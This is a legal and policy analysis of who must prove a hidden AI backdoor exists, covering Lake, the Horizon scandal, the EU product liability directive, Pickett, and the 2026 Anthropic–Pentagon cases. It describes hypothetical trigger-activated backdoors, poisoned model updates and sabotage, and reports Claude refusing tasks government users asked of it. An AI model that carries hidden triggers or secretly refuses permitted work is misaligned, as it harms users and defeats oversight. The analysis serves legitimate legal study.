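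A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires an injury that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally and has either happened or is imminent. The court held that "speculative allegations that voting machines may be hackable are insufficient". For harm to result, Arizona's machines would need a security flaw that allowed manipulation, someone would have to exploit it, the safeguards would have to miss the manipulation, and the manipulation would have to change the outcome. The complaint did not allege that anyone had hacked a machine in Arizona, and the plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that the case was only about possible future hacking.

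Lake and Finchem described the record differently in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They wrote that six experts had testified about the machines, that the evidence showed actual tampering in earlier elections, and that the trial court had disregarded it. Evidence of tampering elsewhere would make the first two steps more plausible, but it would not show that Arizona's safeguards were likely to fail.

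The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on those safeguards in its decision. Arizona tests the machines before and after each election and bans any connection to the internet. Voters mark paper ballots, which the counties keep, and party representatives count a sample by hand. The court contrasted Arizona's system with the one in *Curling v. Kemp*, a Georgia case in which a judge had found a future hack plausible. The plaintiffs there alleged that people had accessed the system several times, and Georgia's machines left no paper trail.

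*Lake* keeps plaintiffs who have only a worry out of court. It does not establish that the machines were secure, or who would have had the burden of proof at a trial. The Ninth Circuit applied *Lake* in December 2023 to voters in Oregon who alleged a "crisis of confidence" and conceded that they did not know whether anyone had manipulated an election, and again in April 2024 to people who feared that hackers would deprive them of their votes.

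A bank that has lost money on approvals it can't explain is in a much better position than one that says only that it can't rule out a backdoor, because it has already suffered an injury. The second bank resembles the Oregon voters, though it might still sue over a broken promise in the contract. A bank can create a counterpart to the paper ballots by having staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's answers, which gives it a record that does not depend on the model. A bank without such a record is closer to the position in Georgia, where nobody could check the machine's count against anything else.

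### Horizon and the computer presumption

English law shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on someone without access to the system. Under section 69 of a 1984 statute, a party relying on a computer-produced statement had to show, among other things, that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that the computer was working correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not.

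The Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local branches, and other staff for theft and fraud. As evidence, it used shortfalls that an accounting system called Horizon showed at their branches. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) describes the prison sentences, fines and confiscations that followed. In December 2019, a High Court judge concluded in a civil suit that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. The government now accepts that hundreds of the convictions were wrong.

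The presumption is moderate in law, because if the defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster needed evidence from inside Horizon to raise that doubt, and the Post Office and its supplier controlled it. In February 2026, a supporter of reform told the House of Lords that defendants "cannot take on the corporation, let alone look in the black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

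Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence between January and April 2025 and proposed to include AI output but leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to abolish the presumption and admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament). She withdrew it after the minister indicated a preference for changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. Peers also asked whether the rules for civil cases would follow (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law on 29 April without the amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026).

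The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft rules on hearsay and direct evidence from computer systems, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made that June, deal largely with other subjects, such as sentencing and support for witnesses. The presumption was therefore still in place in the summer of 2026.

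The committee's worry is reasonable, since most prosecutions now involve some computer record and few defendants dispute that a phone's clock was right. But other countries require more than England does. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that criminal courts in both countries still function.

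Horizon is a strong argument against presuming that software works correctly when one party uses it to accuse another. It is weaker support for making every trainer disprove a backdoor, because the Post Office relied on Horizon to prove its case, while the bank is attacking the trainer's model. The closer parallel to Horizon is the case of a defendant whom a facial recognition system has matched to a crime scene. He would have to cast doubt on a model he has never been able to examine.

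### The European presumption of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, does the most to help the claimant. It counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*, and a correction published in May 2026 applies it to products that reach the market or enter use after 8 December. No court has applied it yet.

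The bank could not use the directive to recover its losses on bad loans, and would have to rely on its contract or other national law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

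Suppose instead that an AI model controls the heating in a family's home. One night it switches off the temperature limit, the boiler overheats and the house burns down. A copy of the controller's log shows that a weather message containing an odd string of characters arrived a minute before the model switched off the limit. The owner says the string triggered a backdoor.

Under Article 10(1), the owner must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This claim is much easier to prove than sabotage, because the owner doesn't have to show that anyone planted the behaviour. A heating controller that lets a string of characters turn off its safety limit is unsafe even if the behaviour arose by accident in training.

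The owner can first ask for documents. Article 9 requires disclosure once a claimant "has presented facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim", and the log and a fire investigator's report might be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume under Article 10(2) that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

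With the log, the owner can send the same message to an identical controller. If the limit switches off again, the owner has a working trigger and hardly needs a presumption. The harder case is one in which the log is incomplete and the test fails. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant meets two conditions despite the disclosure:

- Proving the point is excessively hard for the claimant, for instance because the technology is so complex.
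- The claimant shows that the point is nevertheless likely.

The theorems on undetectable backdoors would help the owner show that a defect is difficult to prove, but not that one is likely. For the second, the owner needs evidence such as similar fires in other homes with the same controller, or an investigator's finding that the valve and the wiring were sound. As in *Lake*, a bare allegation is not enough.

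The directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in a country whose civil courts already use that standard. It would matter more in Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true.

Article 10(5) lets the maker rebut any of these presumptions but does not state how strong the rebuttal must be. A scan that finds no backdoor would usually carry little weight, but the maker could instead show that a faulty valve caused the fire, or that a separate thermostat enforced the limit and the model could not switch it off. Either would answer the claim, so the presumption does not necessarily require the maker to prove that the model has no backdoor, which would be impossible.

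The maker also has defences under Article 11. One lets it escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A maker who received poisoned data from a supplier could argue this, and the better the supplier hid the backdoor, the stronger the argument would be. The theorems would support the argument only if they covered the type of model in the controller, and the owner could reply that records or better control of the random numbers would have exposed the tampering. The defence would be weak if one of the maker's own engineers had planted the backdoor, since someone in the company already knew about it.

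The maker can also try to prove that the defect probably arose after the sale, for example because an intruder edited the weights, but it cannot use this defence for defects due to software, including updates, within its control. The maker is still fully liable if a stranger sent the triggering message, because Article 13 does not reduce liability where a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original maker's control and resells it also counts as a manufacturer, which would help the owner if the backdoor came from someone else's fine-tuning.

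### Inspecting the model under a court order

Courts have already ordered companies to give access to secret software. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Pickett to a fatal shooting. TrueAllele estimates how much more probable the data from a DNA mixture are if a suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. The defence wanted the source code, which the company called a trade secret.

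The company offered an inspection on terms that made it nearly useless. The expert could look at about 170,000 lines of code under supervision and take notes by hand, and would owe $1 million for any breach. TrueAllele's own creator estimated that reading the code would take about eight and a half years. The court held that a defendant can have the code and the development records, under a protective order, if he shows a particularised need. A judge should consider:

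1. whether there is a rational basis for the order, including support from expert testimony
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. any other relevant facts of the case

The state replied that 36 validation studies had tested the program, that guidelines for such software called for testing, not code review, and that courts elsewhere had admitted its results without the code. The court was not persuaded by the studies because the developer or law enforcement agencies had been involved in nearly all of them. The program's creator was an author on six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. A vendor that answers a backdoor claim with its own audits is open to the same objection.

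The court's best example was FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. It had passed validation studies, but reviewers of its code found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without notifying the user, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court also relied on errors in a rival program, STRmix, but that example is weaker. The judges acknowledged that testing had exposed those errors before anyone reviewed the code, and STRmix (2021) later objected that some of the briefs in the case had described its product incorrectly.

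*Pickett* was a criminal case in which the state relied on a novel program whose code people could read. In a dispute over an AI model, looking at the weights on a screen would achieve nothing, so the expert has to run the model, record its activations, compare it with the model it started from and perhaps train copies of it. An order modelled on *Pickett* should therefore let the expert use ordinary tools and provide enough computing power for this work. It can still bar experts who work for competitors, require the weights to stay on a machine without a network connection, and make anyone who leaks them liable for contempt of court. Before the expert starts, both sides should check that the weights match a fingerprint taken at delivery.

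A leak of a frontier model's weights could cost its developer far more than a leak of TrueAllele's code, so the developer might reasonably insist on keeping the weights in its own building. The expert could run the scanner there, as long as the developer does not see the tests in advance and cannot substitute another model.

A court could also appoint its own expert, as US federal judges may do. A neutral expert has no client and can examine secret weights without passing them to the accuser. But a court with only one expert may never hear about that expert's mistakes, and skilled auditors have confused odd but clean models with tampered ones. The expert should therefore test the method on models prepared by someone else, and both sides should be able to question the results. Suitable experts may also be hard to find. In its call for evidence, the British government asked whether there were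 enough people qualified to examine ordinary software.

Access matters most for ordinary backdoors. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so a bank with black-box access cannot run it. With the weights and the training data, an expert may recover a memorised trigger, find poisoned examples or notice that a checkpoint does not follow from the one before it.

If a backdoor is undetectable, an expert with the same access to the weights may find nothing, because finding it would require breaking the cryptography or learning a secret that only the trainer knows. A disclosure order should therefore also cover the random numbers used in training, the programs that generated them, and messages and files that might contain a key, which are more promising places to look. If the expert finds nothing there either, full access has still made the two sides more equal, and the bank can no longer argue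 that it lost because the trainer withheld the evidence.

### Missing records

If a party destroys or withholds evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. In US federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The European directive is stricter with the maker, whose failure to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 is enough for a presumption of defect, whatever the motive.

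The weight of a missing log as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often dishonest trainers lack complete logs than honest ones do. Suppose 30 per cent of honest trainers fail to keep complete logs, and 60 per cent of dishonest ones do. The ratio is 2, which raises the estimated probability that a trainer is dishonest from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50. If the trainer deleted the logs on the day the bank complained, the ratio might be 40, and the estimate would rise to about 29 per cent, which is still less than an even chance.

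An adverse inference that decides the case often goes beyond what the missing record proves. It is justified as deterrence, because without it a guilty trainer would do better to delete the logs than to produce them. The inference deters deletion only if the trainer knew it had to keep the logs. Basing the inference on a contract that lists which records to keep, and for how long, would be much fairer than basing it on a judge's later opinion of what a careful company would have saved.

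### Shifting only the burden of production

A middle course is to leave the burden of persuasion on the accuser but shift the burden of production to the trainer once the accuser has made a specific, testable claim with some evidence. The trainer would then have to hand over the weights and records and offer an explanation. If the court still could not tell whether there was a backdoor, the accuser would lose. If the trainer refused to produce anything, the court could draw an adverse inference.

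| Rule | What the accuser or challenger must show | What the other side must then do | Who loses if the evidence stays balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, as in *Lake* | An actual or imminent injury | Defend the case in the usual way | The accuser |
| English computer presumption | That the software may not have worked correctly | Prove that it did | The party relying on the software |
| Article 10(4) of the directive | Damage, excessive difficulty, and a likely defect or causal link | Rebut the presumption | The maker |
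| Shifted burden of production | A specific, testable claim with some evidence | Produce the model, the records and an explanation | The accuser |

Error costs support a lower threshold for disclosure than for liability. Suppose an inspection would cost the trainer $200,000 and would reveal any backdoor, saving the bank $4 million. The inspection is worth its cost if the probability of a backdoor is above 5 per cent. If it would reveal only half of backdoors, the probability must be above 10 per cent. A positive scan that leaves the estimate at 4 per cent would not justify ordering the inspection, but one that raises it to 47 per cent would, even though the bank could not yet win at trial.

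Another compromise, making the trainer pay in proportion to the probability of a backdoor, would be a mistake for hidden backdoors. Under this rule, a 30 per cent chance of a backdoor would mean paying 30 per cent of the loss. Nobody can reduce the probability to zero, so every accuser could collect something, and a larger claim would bring a larger payment.

The main objection to shifting only the burden of production is that an accuser without access may be unable to say anything specific. Horizon shows how much this depends on what the court accepts as specific. A sub-postmaster could not have pointed to a faulty line of code, but could have described particular shortfalls, with dates, and shown that other branches had reported similar ones. That should have been enough to make the Post Office produce its records of known errors. Likewise, a bank with black-box access should be able to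 rely on a list of approvals it can't explain, without first finding a trigger. The Arizona plaintiffs would still have failed, because they had no event to explain.

In a criminal case, a defendant should have to show even less, because he can lose his liberty and the prosecution has the burden of persuasion. The test in *Pickett* fits this well because the defendant has to explain why he needs the material, but does not have to prove an error before he has seen the code.

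The two disputes over NSA constants show why a party should not automatically lose for failing to explain its choices. Shumow and Ferguson's account of Dual_EC was specific enough to justify requiring the agency to show how it had chosen the point *Q*. If the lack of an explanation counted as proof, the NSA would rightly have lost that dispute. But it would also have lost the one over the elliptic-curve seeds, where the explanation that finally emerged was evidence against a backdoor.

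## The Anthropic supply-chain cases of 2026

A buyer who sues over a hidden backdoor usually has the burden of persuasion, but when a US agency excludes a supplier because of what its product might do, the supplier has to persuade a court that the agency acted unlawfully. Anthropic was in this position in 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. It won in a federal court in California on 27 August and lost in a federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September.

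### Two usage limits and an ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a full account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million.

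That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

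On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

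On 3 March, Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, from 2010, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, from 2018, lets agencies keep risky information technology out of their supply chains. Legal challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

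### From a shut-off to a poisoned update

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that gave the Pentagon's reasons. It was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's order. Michael warned that the Pentagon would have to operate a black box that a hostile company controlled and that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". But his main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also mentioned changes to new models that the Pentagon might not detect, and "drift", in which a model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data.

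Anthropic would need a kill switch or some other remote access to disable a running model. Drift can happen without anyone intending it. Only an undetected change to a new model could be a backdoor in security researchers' sense of the word.

In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Two Anthropic executives gave sworn statements explaining why the company could not. Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't degrade or change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't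 intervene.

The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, left out the shut-off and discussed only updates. In later filings, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning" and wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Lin counted these shifts as evidence that the security reasons were a pretext. Michael may instead have learned how Anthropic delivers its models and properly dropped a claim that was wrong. A version of the concern about updates was also in the memorandum from the start, so the lawyers did not invent it for the lawsuit. But US courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, and the government later dropped its main reason.

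The remaining claim was also much harder to test. Two executives who knew the existing systems could say whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model, but no present fact could fully refute the fear that a future update would contain something harmful.

### What the Pentagon's tests could have found

Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Lin relied on the tests because the government offered no evidence that they would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced.

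Her reasoning is procedurally sound. A court can decide a case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute, and a party that doesn't answer its opponent's evidence can lose as a result. But the tests are weak evidence about a well-hidden backdoor because, like the bank's old loan applications, prompts that imitate ordinary tasks may never include the trigger.

The government could have made this point with Anthropic's own research, such as *Sleeper Agents*, but Lin's order mentions no such study. That research would have countered the claim that testing was enough, but it would not have shown that Anthropic was more likely than another developer to plant a backdoor.

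At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). This is broadly right for hidden backdoors in the largest models, since there are no published detection rates for them. The argument supports the claim that Claude could contain a backdoor, but it also applies to whatever model replaces Claude.

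The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any. This is only slight evidence that Claude has none, but it left the government with no finding about Claude itself to counter Anthropic's evidence.

### Judge Lin's order

Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon's record did not describe, even in general terms, the technical means behind the supposed backdoors. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust as the only ground specific to Anthropic.

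The Pentagon said it had lost trust in Anthropic because the company had insisted on its two limits and criticised the Pentagon in the press. Michael also wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

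The arrangement for a commander to phone a supplier during an operation would have been an open condition of the contract, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would secretly tamper with a model, though a commander could reasonably object to it. Michael identified nothing that the company had done to stop the operation its executive asked about, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Lin concluded that the government had no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

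Lin also held that the facts did not fit section 3252. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read these words as aimed at covert acts, and cited a Senate report about counterfeit or malicious code and other defects that suppliers might introduce. A supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract, she wrote, because the statute would then place no real limit on the Secretary.

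The Pentagon also skipped several steps. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that conclusion but did not discuss any alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

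These steps are especially useful when nobody can test the underlying claim. An official outside the negotiation might have asked how Anthropic could reach a model on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic might have raised the same question if the Pentagon had shown it the memorandum beforehand. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

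### Whether a signature would have removed the risk

Lin's largest disagreement with the government was about motive. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says on public issues. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term was reason enough by itself.

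But the government had also told the court that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and policy judgements into a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's actions by signing. Her inference goes somewhat too far, because Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. The government could also reply that a supplier that signs shows some willingness to cooperate, even if it could still cheat.

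The offer is also hard to reconcile with the government's concern about sabotage. If Anthropic might secretly poison Claude, its signature on a contract would give little protection, since a saboteur would willingly sign. If a signature was enough to satisfy the Pentagon, its real objection was probably to the two limits, which Anthropic had never hidden.

Some of the government's other conduct fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, then its newest model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. An agency may want a model for finding security holes and still not trust it in a weapon, but that only partly explains the NSA's use, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and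 does some of its most sensitive work.

Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic advance notice and a hearing, and broken the statute. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his order to contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

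### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. On 8 April, they refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion during the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

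At the oral argument on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even setting the kill switch aside, the government still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, presented trust as the main issue and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

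In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude was a national security risk. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. The court gave three main reasons. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to keep it from doing certain tasks. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

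All three reasons concern restrictions that Anthropic acknowledges. The company publishes a "constitution", a set of principles that it trains Claude to follow, and Katsas quoted Amodei on how this training gives the model values and a character. A model trained this way might refuse a military task even if nobody planted a trigger. The majority could therefore uphold the exclusion without deciding whether Claude might contain a backdoor.

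Lin had described some of the same facts differently, finding that the two limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. She also discussed refusals by the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing suggested that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously. Her findings are compatible with the majority's, because even if only a contract forbids certain uses, the model's general training can still make it unreliable for some tasks that the contract allows.

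### What "manipulate" means

Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Katsas read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk even if it acts openly and in good faith.

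The text supports this reading. Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the older one has "subvert". "Maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which suggests that the drafters knew how to require malice when they wanted to. The broader reading also fits the purpose of protecting military systems, because soldiers under attack are in the same danger whether Claude refuses to help them out of malice or out of principle.

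Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute targets subversive and deceptive acts. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument. Her view has support in the statute's text. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it, which here include sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

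It is hard to say where the broader reading stops. Every software supplier decides what its product will and won't do, and many products have safety limits that a customer might want to remove. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, likewise objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

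The government can reply that the statute has other limits. The Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. If "manipulate" covers honest disagreements about a product's limits, these findings would be the main safeguard against abuse, and courts would need to check them closely. Simply not renewing a contract would often be a less intrusive way to deal with a supplier whose terms the Pentagon dislikes. In California, the government answered that non-renewal would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply.

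### Future versions of Claude

The courts also had to consider models Anthropic had not yet made. In California, the government argued that a future version might contain a vulnerability. Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, so it had time to give Anthropic notice and hear its response before acting. Her answer is convincing on the question she was deciding, which was whether there was an emergency.

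The Pentagon can refuse a new version, but this is less convincing as a complete answer to the risk, because it then has to keep using an ageing one. Axios reported that the point came up at the argument in Washington, where AI in three months was described as "totally different from the AI of today". A customer that depends on regular replacements has to trust its supplier each time it accepts one.

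The majority in Washington also relied on a prediction when it upheld a finding about the "continued integration" of Claude into the Pentagon's systems. A prediction that open restrictions will continue has a reasonable basis, because Anthropic had said it would keep its two limits and it trains each new model to follow its principles. Neither practice involves deception, so a prediction that the company would hide a backdoor in the next version would need other evidence.

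### Why both rulings can stand

| | Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the court reviewed | The orders of 27 February and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Main security concern | Anthropic might secretly poison an update | Claude might not perform as the Pentagon needs |
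| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late, with no emergency to excuse it | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The different statutes explain most of the conflict. A supplier that openly refuses a customer's terms can fall outside one statute's definition of an adversary who might "subvert" a system and still be a person who might "manipulate" a product under the other. The actions under review also differed, since Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

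The two courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. They concern separate determinations, but Hegseth made both on the same day, after the same negotiation. He could have had a lawful reason for one and an unlawful reason for the other, but it seems more likely that the courts drew different conclusions from much the same events. Anthropic's request for a rehearing cites the conflict with Lin's ruling as one reason for the full court to hear the case.

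Neither court determined whether Claude has a hidden backdoor. Lin described the risk of secret poisoning as "undisputedly hypothetical", and the D.C. Circuit based its ruling on restrictions that Anthropic admits. An expert would therefore be wrong to cite the September ruling as evidence that Claude is compromised, or the August ruling as evidence that it has no backdoor.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March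 preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit. When she ruled in August, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided.

### Deference to a security prediction

Courts have good reasons to defer to officials about national security. Officials may know things they cannot make public, they have experience that judges lack, and they often have to act before anyone can be sure. A mistake can also kill people. If a sabotaged model could lead to defeat in a battle, even a small chance of sabotage might justify excluding its supplier.

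In California, the first of these reasons did not apply. The government filed its entire record on the court's public docket and did not claim that secrecy had prevented it from giving Anthropic notice. Lin could therefore see everything the Pentagon said it had relied on. If the Pentagon had relied on an intelligence report about planned sabotage, she would have had a much harder case.

Courts also have stronger reasons to defer on predictions than on the facts behind them. How Anthropic's leaders would behave in a war is a matter of judgement, and a court has little basis for replacing the Pentagon's judgement with its own. Whether Anthropic can shut off a deployed model is a fact about how the system works now. Lin checked that fact, and the government stopped defending its original claim. If she had deferred, that mistaken claim would have remained the main reason for the designation.

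Checking such facts matters more when the stakes are high. When the feared harm is very large, a small change in its estimated probability can decide whether an exclusion is worthwhile. If courts defer to an agency on the size of the harm, its probability and the underlying facts, the agency can justify excluding almost any supplier. A court can largely defer on the size and probability of the harm and still require the agency to get the facts right and to identify something that makes this supplier a greater risk than others.

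The D.C. Circuit's decision can be defended on these terms. The court relied on actual refusals and a dispute about a real operation, then let the Secretary decide how much uncertainty the military should accept. Lin would probably answer that these facts are evidence of a disagreement, and that section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage. Lin and the D.C. Circuit differ more over which risk the law covers than over how much deference the Pentagon deserves.

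### A risk that every supplier shares

Anthropic's best argument about hidden backdoors was that every AI supplier presents the same risk. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if it is necessary to protect national security "by reducing supply chain risk". If every supplier has, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly poisoning a model, the Pentagon would not reduce that risk by replacing Claude with a competitor's model.

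The government could reasonably deal with a common danger one supplier at a time if it planned to apply the same standard to the others or to use fewer opaque models altogether. But Hegseth was planning to buy similar technology from companies with fewer objections. He had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, and that those vendors had never raised such concerns.

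A better reply is that a supplier's stated intentions can distinguish it from the rest. Anthropic believes that some military uses of AI are wrong or unsafe, and it trains values into its models. A company with no such beliefs has one less motive to interfere. If this motive raised the chance of secret poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, replacing Anthropic with such a company would lower the chance by 2 in 1,000, which might matter a great deal if enough lives were at stake.

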